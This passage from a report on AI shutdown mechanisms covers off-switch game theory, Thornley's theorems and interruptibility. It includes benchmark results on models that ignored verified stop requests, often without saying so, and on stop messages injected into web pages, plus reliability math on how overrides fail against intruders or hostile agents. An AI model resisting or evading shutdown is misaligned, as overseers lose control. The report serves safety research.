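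Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot's options are worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- turning itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who always decides correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does best to wait for the human's decision because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action and would gain nothing by leaving the off switch enabled.

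Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε.

That stays above 1 until ε reaches 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should wait even for someone whose judgment is only slightly better than a coin toss. But the result depends on how unsure the robot is. In the table, only the robot's confidence changes, and the payoffs stay the same.

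| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the operator errs one time in ten, as HSE assumes, this robot would stop waiting once its confidence exceeded about 95%.

An AI system should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. Suppose an action is really worth −20, but a design error has left the robot certain that it is worth +10. If ε is the probability that the human wrongly stops the robot, it calculates that waiting for the human's decision loses 10ε in expected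 value and gains nothing, so any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the switch. The design error that produces the harmful action also removes the safeguard against it, which makes this a common-cause failure.

A robot programmed to doubt itself too much will be bad at its job, and the problem gets worse as the number of actions it has to choose from grows. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

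Training may make the problem worse. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without an option to say that the answers can't be compared. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a perfectly rational person without that option may choose differently on different occasions, so the system may treat them as error-prone. In the example, the robot would then overestimate ε and have less reason to wait. More information doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, telling either of them more can make the AI wait more or less, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

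### Interrupting a system that is still learning

A system that learns by trial and error can also learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers care more about the boxes outside. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

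Their solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior instead of an event in its surroundings, and to choose a learning method that ignores such changes. Two common methods differ in this respect. Both estimate what an action is worth by adding the immediate reward r to the estimated value Q of the next action, discounted by a factor γ:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (Q of the best next action), even if a person has just forced the robot to do something else.
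- Sarsa uses r + γ × (Q of the next action the robot actually took), so forced stops change its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually chooses its actions as though nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa does the same if it is changed slightly to use the action the robot would have chosen if left alone.

The proof has an awkward condition for an override. A robot that people always stop in the same place might never find out what lies beyond it, so while it is learning it has to ignore some of the presses. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it ignores one press in ten in a situation it has met 100 times, and one in 100 after 10,000 times. Those are failures on demand. (A robot that has finished learning can obey every press.)

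The result also assumes that the designers have given the robot the correct reward, so it covers stops for rain or for a person in the way, but not stops needed because the reward is wrong. It is unclear whether the result extends to methods that adjust behavior directly without estimating the value of each action. Developers train many language models with such methods.

### Thornley's theorems and his answer to them

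Thornley asked what a system with consistent preferences would do about its button. Take a delivery agent that expects to make 100 deliveries if nobody presses the button and 40 if somebody does. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a press. It can lower that to 10% or raise it to 90%. It then expects this many deliveries:

- preventing the press: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94
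- leaving the button alone: 70
- pressing it: 46

The first theorem generalizes the example. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. If interfering has no downside for the agent, a difference of a single delivery is enough to make it interfere. The second theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarize it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

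Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. Five are fairly standard conditions on consistent choice, such as the condition that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem depends most on the sixth, which is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button and cares only about what happens as a result. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent with a strong enough dislike of tampering, but Thornley argues that this dislike would be hard to train into a system.

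He proposes to remove a different preference instead. His agent would still prefer 100 deliveries to 90 in a day of the same length, but would have no preference between a long day and a short one, so it would gain nothing by changing the time of its shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on small grid puzzles. The agents collected coins and could press a button to postpone the end of the game. After training, they chose short and long games about equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

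The approach then depends on whether training can instill this lack of preference about how long it runs in a system that does real work, and whether the lack of preference lasts when the system meets something new. Even then, it removes only the motive to resist shutdown and gives the agent no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

### Ranking the stop command above every other goal

Benavoli and colleagues start from the simpler idea of rewarding the system for obeying. Suppose the system can gain up to 10 on each task by ignoring a stop command, and obeying earns a bonus of 25. It obeys when one task is left, but when three are left it can gain 30 by carrying on, so it ignores the command. No fixed bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 5, so the reward would no longer distinguish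 good work from bad.

They conclude that the stop command has to rank above the system's other goals, not just carry more weight. The system first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the value of the work only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. It would then choose obeying for a gain of 5 over disobeying for a gain of a million, but would still choose obeying for 10 over obeying for 5. The same ranking stops a system from switching itself off when it has been told to keep running.

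The proof assumes that the value of stopping doesn't depend on the task in progress. That assumption fails for the agent in the water supply example, which might stop with a flushing valve open. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the surrounding equipment has to bring the system to a safe state, but the designer still has to choose that state. They also assume that human error affects only judgments about the task, never the stop instruction. An intruder who could forge that instruction could override everything else.

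A strict ranking also handles small risks badly. A robot whose top rule was never to kill might refuse to drive, because every journey carries a chance of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider "shut down when told" clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, but leave open how to build the ranking into a working system. Messages can also get lost, and a system that put obedience above everything might spend its time checking for a command it had missed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses ranked goals, in a design that waits for a human whenever it can. The paper points out that a system can accept every correction and still do more harm than good.

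### Making shutdown the main goal

Thornley's first theorem implies that a system that prefers to be off will try to get itself switched off. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) uses this tendency as a safeguard. The system's main goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work for as long as it can't achieve the first.

The developers keep the system inside two software enclosures, one within the other, with an off button between them. They make the outer enclosure as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability could get through it. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access can set up a web page that shuts the system down when the system visits it. A system without such abilities can't reach the button and keeps working, while a dangerously capable one presses it. The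 relief valve in Goteti's plant works on the same principle, opening at 4 bar because the vessel can bear only 5.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system. It needs four things to be true of every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is already enough to break out of the inner enclosure.
2. The developers test a system between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
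3. That system breaks out and presses the button at once.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, with danger starting at 50 and the inner enclosure giving way at 40. If one generation of systems scores 38 and the next scores 55, the developers get no warning before a system becomes dangerous. Real abilities don't lie on one scale, so the developers would need a way out of the inner enclosure for each dangerous ability, including those they haven't thought of. The third condition requires the system to have acquired the goal its designers intended, which is in doubt when an AI system misbehaves. The fourth condition may be the least likely to hold, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure.

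Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the design as an addition to other safeguards. Unlike most overrides, the design has the advantage of not needing anyone to notice the danger or give an order. But it responds to a system's ability rather than to harm, so it wouldn't stop a weak system that was sending money to the wrong accounts.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that these theorems show it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying them. To rule out compliance, Thornley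 would have to show that advanced systems will be badly confused about what people want, or won't care.

The off-switch game suggests that a request changes an agent's decision only if the agent has some doubt about its goal or gives weight to what people ask. A serious enough design error can remove both, so a designer who doesn't know what has gone wrong can't assume that either remains.

Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) about situations absent from a system's training. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For each goal that favors shutting down in the new situation, swapping two of the rewards can produce others that favor staying on. With nine such alternatives for each goal, the chance that the system accepts a shutdown is at most about one in ten. Thorstad replies that modern systems generalize,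 and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to the assumption of equal chances, but it doesn't address the more modest worry that training includes few real shutdown requests. Thorstad agrees that adding more could help.

His other complaint is about performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long game, while Thornley's agent, which chooses between them at random, averages 50.5 coins. The loss grows without limit as the long game's payoff rises. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves this out. In their defense, an operator may not want the agent to decide how long it runs, and can always run it again. The loss would be small for an agent that does ten-minute jobs, but could be large for one that manages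 a project for a year.

Thorstad expects that even opponents of the catastrophe argument won't deny that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. An override for a bank or a water supply has to work in those situations, whether or not humanity is at risk.

### How current models respond to a stop request

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents doing software work and asked seven models to continue from there. They tested each model on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, for a total of 63,000 trials. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorized operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks.

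Some models checked the signature, found it valid and carried on. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after a successful check. The models' stated reasons included a wish to finish the work, although this doesn't prove what caused the behavior.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the test with plain text requests that the models had no way to check. In a further test, they hid a stop request in a file or database result that the agent read while working, where the right response was to ignore it. These are the results for one set of command-line tasks:

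| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

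Without a signature, models that readily obey stop requests are mostly also easy for an intruder to stop. A designer using two pressure sensors faces the same tradeoff between failures on demand and false stops. Signatures seem to ease this tradeoff, at least for genuine requests, since Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of them without a signature and none with one.

In 77% of the failures without a signature, the model kept working without saying that it wouldn't stop, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss most of them. Biyani and colleagues only recorded each model's answer and didn't check whether anything shut down. A model that talked its operator out of sending a request would also get a perfect score. The models were pursuing tasks that someone had given them, so the results provide little evidence about a system with an unwanted goal of its own.

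### Stop messages on web pages

A website under attack by somebody else's agent can't send it an authorized command, but it can put a message on the page telling the agent to stop. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether agents obey such messages. It has 550 malicious and 250 benign tasks for web-browsing agents. The stop message is on the second page the agent visits, so every agent that hasn't already refused the task will read it. On the open internet, an agent might skip the page or cut the message out, so the results are an upper limit on what such messages could achieve.

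They compared four kinds of message: a direct command to stop, a legal warning, a string of characters optimized by an algorithm, and a text selected by an automated search. Averaged over the four messages, the share of runs stopped, excluding those the model had already refused, ranged from 9% for Gemma 4 to 46% for GPT-5.2. The best combination of message and model reached 98%. When the agent's operator had told it in advance to ignore such messages, the two most effective kinds stopped only 16% and 8% of runs. Anyone who deliberately sends an agent to do harm can give it that instruction.

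The benign tasks show what these messages do to everyone else. Lee and colleagues ran this part on GPT-5.2 only.

| Message on the page | Malicious runs it stopped | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimized string | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| Text found by search | 50.0% | 22.0% |

Every message also disrupted benign agents. Of the messages that worked reasonably well, the text found by search blocked the fewest benign tasks, but it still blocked more than half of them. If one visiting agent in 1,000 were malicious, that text would block about 1,100 legitimate tasks for each malicious agent it stopped. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings. That would limit the damage, but an agent paying its owner's electricity bill would still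 encounter the message.

### Which causes a cooperative stop covers

A cooperative stop works as long as the part of the system that responds to the command is sound. How likely that is depends on the cause:

- Random hardware fault: it covers a broken pump or a bad sensor among the equipment that the system controls. It doesn't cover a crash of the server that runs the model, because a crashed program can't read the command.
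- Design error: it covers a mistake in the task, such as a wrong chlorine dose. It fails if the mistake affects how the system treats stop commands, or makes it certain of the wrong goal.
- Intrusion: it offers little protection, because an intruder who controls the system's instructions can tell it to ignore a stop. The intruder may also be able to forge one.
- An AI system with an unwanted goal: it works only if the system still accepts a stop in spite of that goal, and nobody can take this for granted in an emergency.

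Adding a cooperative stop to one that acts from outside can still reduce failures. Suppose the outside stop fails on one demand in 100 and the cooperative stop on one in ten, independently of each other. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of one in 1,000. But if half of all demands came from intruders or systems that refuse to cooperate, the cooperative stop would be useless in those cases, and the pair would fail on about one demand in 180.

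Cooperation also helps operators stop the agent's work in an orderly way, since the agent may have the only complete list of the valves it has opened and the payments it has started. Asking for the list first would give a hostile system time to act, so it is safer to cut the agent's access, then ask for the list and check it against records the agent couldn't change.

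## Judging whether one override covers every cause

The calculated failure rate for the pair of stops in the last example was much higher when intruders and uncooperative systems were counted separately. A designer can do the same calculation for any override with a failure rate for each cause and a rough estimate of how common each cause is.

### Adding up the causes

Write p(c) for the share of demands that come from cause c, and q(c) for the chance that the override fails when c is the cause. Then

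chance of failure on demand = Σ p(c) × q(c),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the causes. The shares have to total 1, so an incident with two causes, like the one at Hugging Face, counts only once. (It is prudent to count it under the cause that is harder on the override.)

Suppose a company can stop an AI agent in two ways. One is a software stop, a program on the agent's own server that ends its session. The other is a power cut, a relay with its own wiring that cuts the server's electricity. All figures in this example are invented.

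| Cause | Share of demands | Software stop fails | Share × failure | Power cut fails | Share × failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Design error | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Intrusion | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| AI system with an unwanted goal | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.101 | | 0.015 |

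The software stop still works after most hardware faults, while the relay that cuts the power sticks once in 100 demands. An intruder or a hostile agent that controls the server can usually disable the software stop. To get around the power cut, it would have to move its work to another machine before the power went off.

About 89% of the software stop's failures come from intrusions and unwanted goals, which are the rarest 10% of causes. If the company's engineers eliminated every failure that follows a hardware fault, the stop's overall probability of failure would still be 0.100. Staff who had used the software stop only after hardware faults would believe that it fails once in 1,000 demands, when the true figure is about one in ten.

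### Why separate overrides fail together

If the company installs both stops and either can shut the agent down, it is tempting to multiply the totals. That gives 0.101 × 0.015 = 0.0015, or one failure in about 660 demands. The right method is to multiply within each cause and then add:

(0.70 × 0.001 × 0.01) + (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01) + (0.08 × 0.9 × 0.05) + (0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0055.

The pair therefore fails about once in 180 demands, 3.6 times as often as the first method suggests.

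Nothing in the example connects the two stops. During an intrusion, for instance, the power cut is equally likely to fail whether or not the software stop has worked. But a software stop failure is evidence about the cause. It raises the chance that the company is dealing with an intruder or a hostile agent from 10% to 89%. Because the power cut is less reliable against both, its chance of failing rises from 1.5% to 5.5%. The beta-factor model has no term for this, because it counts only faults that disable both channels at once.

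Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for separately written versions of a program. They define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the proportion of programmers whose version would get it wrong. Even if two programmers work in complete isolation, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

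The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so the pair never does better than independence would predict, and matches that prediction only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% in another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of the 25% that independence would predict.

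The gap is much wider when the hard inputs are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles 99% of demands perfectly and many programs fail on the rest. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. Assuming the failures were independent would give 0.003% for the pair, less than a hundredth of the true figure. The formula also fits Knight and Leveson's own explanation for their students' shared errors.

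Adding versions helps less than one would expect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, getting below one failure in a billion took five versions under the independence formula but seventeen under their own model. They had to assume the spread of difficulty, since nobody had measured it. Majority voting can even do harm, because if most programmers get an input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong answer more likely. The same would happen with three copies of the software stop if two had to work for the agent to stop. During an intrusion each copy fails nine times in ten, so the group would fail 97% of the time.

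Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that programmers write by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulties, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A × average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if one tends to work well where the other does badly, and then both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

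This matters for choosing a backup. Suppose the company could also install a hand-operated breaker that no network reaches. It corrodes, so it fails on 5% of demands after a hardware fault but only 1% under each of the other causes. Its total is 0.038, more than twice that of the power cut. The pairs compare like this:

| Pair | Product of the totals | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two software stops | 0.0101 | 0.0815 |
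| Software stop and power cut | 0.0015 | 0.0055 |
| Software stop and breaker | 0.0038 | 0.0010 |
| Two power cuts | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Power cut and breaker | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

The breaker is a better backup for the software stop than a second software stop, which would add almost nothing. The breaker is less reliable, but it works best in the situations where the software stop fails.

Two power cuts also do far better than a software stop paired with a power cut, which fits a warning from Littlewood and colleagues that a diverse pair can be worse than two of the same good design. But the table is based on the assumption that the two power cuts fail independently under each cause. An intruder who had moved the agent to another machine would defeat both at once. If every power-cut failure during an intrusion or under a hostile agent affected both cuts, they would fail together on 0.6% of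 demands, slightly more often than the software stop and power cut.

A designer can tell whether the covariance is positive or negative without knowing the shares. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses an inequality of Chebyshev's to show that if two failure rates both rise with the same difficulty, their covariance can't be negative. The failure rates of the software stop and the power cut rise or stay the same as the cause becomes more hostile, so multiplying their total failure rates never overstates the risk that both fail. The breaker's failure rate falls as the cause becomes more hostile, so by the same reasoning its covariance with either of the other two can't be positive.

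The paper is about AI models that write software and models that check it. A builder and a checker with the same training tend to find the same things difficult, so the checker is likely to miss the flaws the builder introduces. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that programs written by language models still have correlated failures, though the models are a plentiful new source of different versions.

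Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Their doubt applies mainly to software, where it is hard to know what a programming team will find difficult. A company has firmer grounds for expecting that an intruder can't reach a breaker through a network the breaker isn't connected to. But the 0.0010 in the table depends on the breaker's 1% failure rate during an intrusion, and the company would need evidence for that rate.

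### When nobody knows the shares

The shares of demands assigned to each cause are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. Maintenance records can show how often parts break, but de Salis considers the data on attacks too thin for any precise figure. Many tests have measured how often AI systems resist being stopped, but there are no real-world rates. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In another benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehavior, at about 16%. Both figures come from staged situations, so a company can't use either to determine whether hostile agents will account for 2% or 20% of its demands.

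One response is to ignore the shares and rank overrides by their worst case, the largest q(c) for any cause. The failure rate is an average of the q(c) values weighted by the shares, so it can't exceed the worst case, whatever the shares are.

| Override | Average with the shares above | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Software stop | 0.101 | 0.9 |
| Power cut | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| Breaker | 0.038 | 0.05 |

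The power cut does better than the software stop on both measures, and only a large error in estimating each cause's share of demands would change that. If the other three causes stay in the same proportion to each other, the software stop has the better average only when hardware faults make up more than 97% of demands.

The power cut and the breaker are harder to rank because the power cut performs better on average but worse in the worst case. The breaker would have the better average only if hardware faults made up less than about 29% of demands.

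Ranking by worst case has two serious weaknesses. It gives a cause that occurs once in a thousand years as much weight as one that occurs every month. It also depends on which causes are on the list. If someone adds "an attacker with a key to the building destroys the equipment", all three overrides will fail almost every time in that case, and the ranking will no longer distinguish between them.

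Partial knowledge often allows a better choice. Suppose the company's records show that hardware faults cause at least 70% of demands, but the company doesn't know how the rest divide. The power cut's average is then at most 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.037. The breaker's could be as high as 0.05, if hardware faults caused every demand. This comparison favors the power cut and doesn't require an estimate of how common hostile agents are.

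For intrusions, it is wise to lean toward the worst case even when past data look reassuring. An attacker who learns that a company relies on its software stop has a new reason to attack it, so a large q for intrusion can also increase the share of intrusions. Publishing a relay's failure rate, by contrast, doesn't make the relay stick more often.

### Does a design for a hostile system cover everything else?

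Designing the override only for a hostile system would avoid having to guess what share of failures each cause accounts for. A hostile system can imitate any bug or broken part, so an override that works against it should apparently work against the other causes too.

Computer science has a precise version of this argument, known as Byzantine fault tolerance. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The traitors stand for faulty computers that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. Because the model lets a traitor do anything, it covers a damaged chip, a bug and a saboteur, and nobody has to find out which of these caused the failure.

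Suppose a monitor orders three controllers either to stop a machine or to keep it running, and any one of the four devices may be faulty. The method for this case works as follows:

1. The monitor sends its order to each controller.
2. Each controller tells the other two what it received.
3. Each controller now has three reports and follows the majority. It treats a missing report as an order to stop.

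If one controller is faulty, each of the other two still has two true reports, which outvote the false one. If the monitor is faulty and sends conflicting orders, the controllers exchange them accurately, so all three have the same three reports and take the same action.

With only two controllers, the method breaks down. One of them hears "stop" from the monitor, and the other controller claims that the monitor told it to keep running. The first controller can't tell which of the two is lying. In general, Lamport and colleagues prove that surviving f arbitrary failures takes at least 3f + 1 participants, which means four for one failure and seven for two. (Two-out-of-three sensors get by with fewer because a single trusted logic solver compares them. The limit also disappears if the participants can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge.)

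Some AI oversight researchers follow the same principle. They test safeguards as if the model might be hostile, without trying to find out whether it is.

The argument is sound for the behavior of the system that has to be stopped, but not for the override's own faults or the people who use it. The Byzantine result, for example, holds only for up to f failures. If four controllers each fail independently on one demand in 100, two or more fail together about once in 1,700 demands. If they all run the same program and a bug disables it once in 1,000 demands, the bug alone defeats the group more often than all the independent failures together. Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals carry out the procedure correctly, but a design error can make every controller act like a disloyal general at the same time.

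Agreement among the controllers doesn't make their decision right. Lamport and colleagues say they don't try to define a bad plan. If the monitor correctly applies a trip limit that is too high, the controllers will all agree to keep running. Lamport and colleagues also assume that every message arrives intact, but a flooded network can prevent that even when there is no traitor.

The breaker in the example is a simpler case. It is almost immune to intruders and hostile agents, and it usually fails because of corrosion.

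A login that keeps out intruders can also block someone who is trying to stop a failure. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account.

Speed causes a similar conflict. A sudden, complete stop works best against a hostile system, because a warning gives it time to act. Suppose an abrupt stop always works but does $5 million in damage to a process plant, while an orderly shutdown costs $200,000. Suppose also that one demand in ten comes from a hostile source, which defeats the orderly shutdown half the time. If a missed stop costs L, the orderly shutdown costs an average of $200,000 + 0.05 × L per demand, so the abrupt stop is cheaper only if L is more than $96 million.

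A designer is still right to assume hostility when working out who can interfere with the override. Perez concludes that a stop has to depend on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around, and such controls also resist bugs and most intruders. After meeting that standard, the designer still has to check for corrosion, wrong trip limits, locked-out rescuers and the harm the stop itself can do.

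### One mechanism or several

If different incidents need different kill switches, as Feldgoise and colleagues think, some diagnosis has to come before the stop.

The invented figures suggest that several mechanisms used together can cover several causes without anyone having to diagnose the failure or choose between them. An operator who always identified the cause correctly and used the best single stop for it (the software stop for a hardware fault, the breaker for an intrusion) would fail on 0.37% of demands. An operator who always used the software stop and the breaker together, without diagnosing anything, would fail on only 0.10%.

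Feldgoise and colleagues have a stronger argument about disruption, because nobody would want to use the broadest stops every time. The sensible compromise is to use all the narrow, less disruptive stops together and keep the broad ones for when those fail or there is no time to find out whether they worked.

Perez argues for several stopping points on different grounds, namely that a stop at any one point leaves something running. Perez lists six points, and these three show the problem:

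- If the agent loses one tool, its program may try another.
- If the server running that program shuts down, the program can start again elsewhere.
- Cutting the power stops only the local equipment, and it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

The list isn't complete either. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which Perez says the incident revealed as another point where someone could have stopped them. Perez therefore wants the law to require everyone who controls such a point to maintain the ability to stop the system there, under a plan agreed before the system goes into use. Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute. The companies that worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, could not compel any member to act, because a member they tried to compel would have left.

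The effect of adding stopping points on safety depends on how they combine. Suppose three companies each control one, and each independently acts in time on 95% of demands. If any one company can stop the agent alone, the stop fails about once in 8,000 demands. If all three must act, it fails on 14% of demands, nearly three times as often as with a single company. Most of Perez's examples require all the points to act, because each point alone leaves a different part of the activity running. The agreed plan is therefore at least as important as the number of stopping points.

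The case for one simple stop is that people have to use it. After the death at Davis station, where no rider pressed the stop button, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding passengers to use it. When the same escalator caught a woman in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, according to reports that Perez cites. One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, and news coverage of the earlier death may also have made people more likely to act. But since the button hadn't changed, any improvement came from how people responded.

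The chance that nobody operates the stop, h, has a large effect on the calculation. The chance of failure becomes h + (1 − h) × Σ p(c) × q(c). With HSE's working figure of one in ten for h, the power cut alone fails on about 11.4% of demands. Adding the breaker lowers that to 10.0%. Halving h instead, with no new equipment, lowers it to 6.4%. If a panel of several switches made people hesitate and h rose to 20%, the extra equipment would make the company less safe. A stop that triggers automatically does not depend on h, which is a good reason to have one wherever a reliable trigger exists.

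Perez supports simple controls as well, and proposes that equipment run by an agent have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a login. This is compatible with having several stopping points, because one button can trigger several mechanisms. In the example, a single press could trigger the software stop and open the breaker. If an abrupt stop would endanger the plant, the button could start an orderly shutdown instead.

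All the mechanisms then share the button. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, it raises the failure rate of the software stop and the breaker from 0.10% to 0.20%. The breaker should therefore keep its own handle, so that someone can still operate it when the button fails.

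## Testing an override

The failure rates given for the software stop, the power cut and the breaker were only illustrations. The rates for a real override have to come from tests and maintenance records. Testing is also often the only way to find out that an override has already broken.

### Proof tests

A fault in an idle shutoff valve can go unnoticed for years, so staff run proof tests, operating the valve at regular intervals. Automatic diagnostics almost never detect a fault while the valve is open, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*.

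In the beta-factor example, the single stop channel had hidden faults at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a yearly test, its average chance of failure on demand (λτ/2) was 0.0088. A quarterly test cuts that to 0.0022. Faults occur just as often, but each lasts six and a half weeks on average instead of six months.

IEC 61511 bases the test schedule on this calculation. The 2003 edition requires a written procedure for every safety function and a test of the whole chain, from the sensor to the final element. The parts can have different schedules, since a valve may need testing more often than a logic solver.

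Closing a valve completely usually means shutting down the plant, which is expensive and carries some risk. Many plants therefore also use partial tests, which move the valve 15% or 20% of the way to show that it isn't stuck. Suppose a partial test finds 80% of the faults and staff run it every two months (1,460 hours), with a full test once a year. The average is then

0.8 × λ × 1,460/2 + 0.2 × λ × 8,760/2 = 0.0029,

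a third of the figure for the yearly test alone.

Tests can also cause faults. If technicians forget to remove a bypass after one test in 500, and nobody notices until the next test, this mistake adds 0.002 to the average however often they test. The quarterly figure rises to 0.0042, and monthly testing would lower it only to 0.0027.

### Tests that miss some faults

The simple formula assumes that a test finds every hidden fault, which is possible only if the test conditions match those of a real demand. Rausand and Lundteigen call this unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. If the test finds a fraction C of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every T hours, the average becomes

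Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2.

With a yearly test that finds 80% of faults and an overhaul every ten years, the first term is 0.0070 and the second is 0.0175. The total is about 0.025, almost three times the figure for a perfect test, and the 20% of faults that the test misses account for more than two-thirds of it.

| Test | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Yearly, finds every fault | 0.0088 |
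| Yearly, finds 80%, overhaul every ten years | 0.0245 |
| Quarterly, finds 80%, overhaul every ten years | 0.0193 |
| Yearly, finds 90%, overhaul every ten years | 0.0166 |
| Yearly, finds 80%, overhaul every five years | 0.0158 |

Running the incomplete test four times as often reduces the risk by only about a fifth. Improving the test or overhauling the equipment sooner reduces it more.

At BP's refinery in Texas City, technicians tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. In 2005 liquid overfilled the equipment, the alarm did not sound, and there was an explosion. Investigators later found a defect in the float. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says the rod had hidden the defect because it lifted the float whether or not the float could rise on its own. Testing more often with the rod would still have missed the defect. The alarm's manufacturer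 recommended testing it by raising the liquid level instead.

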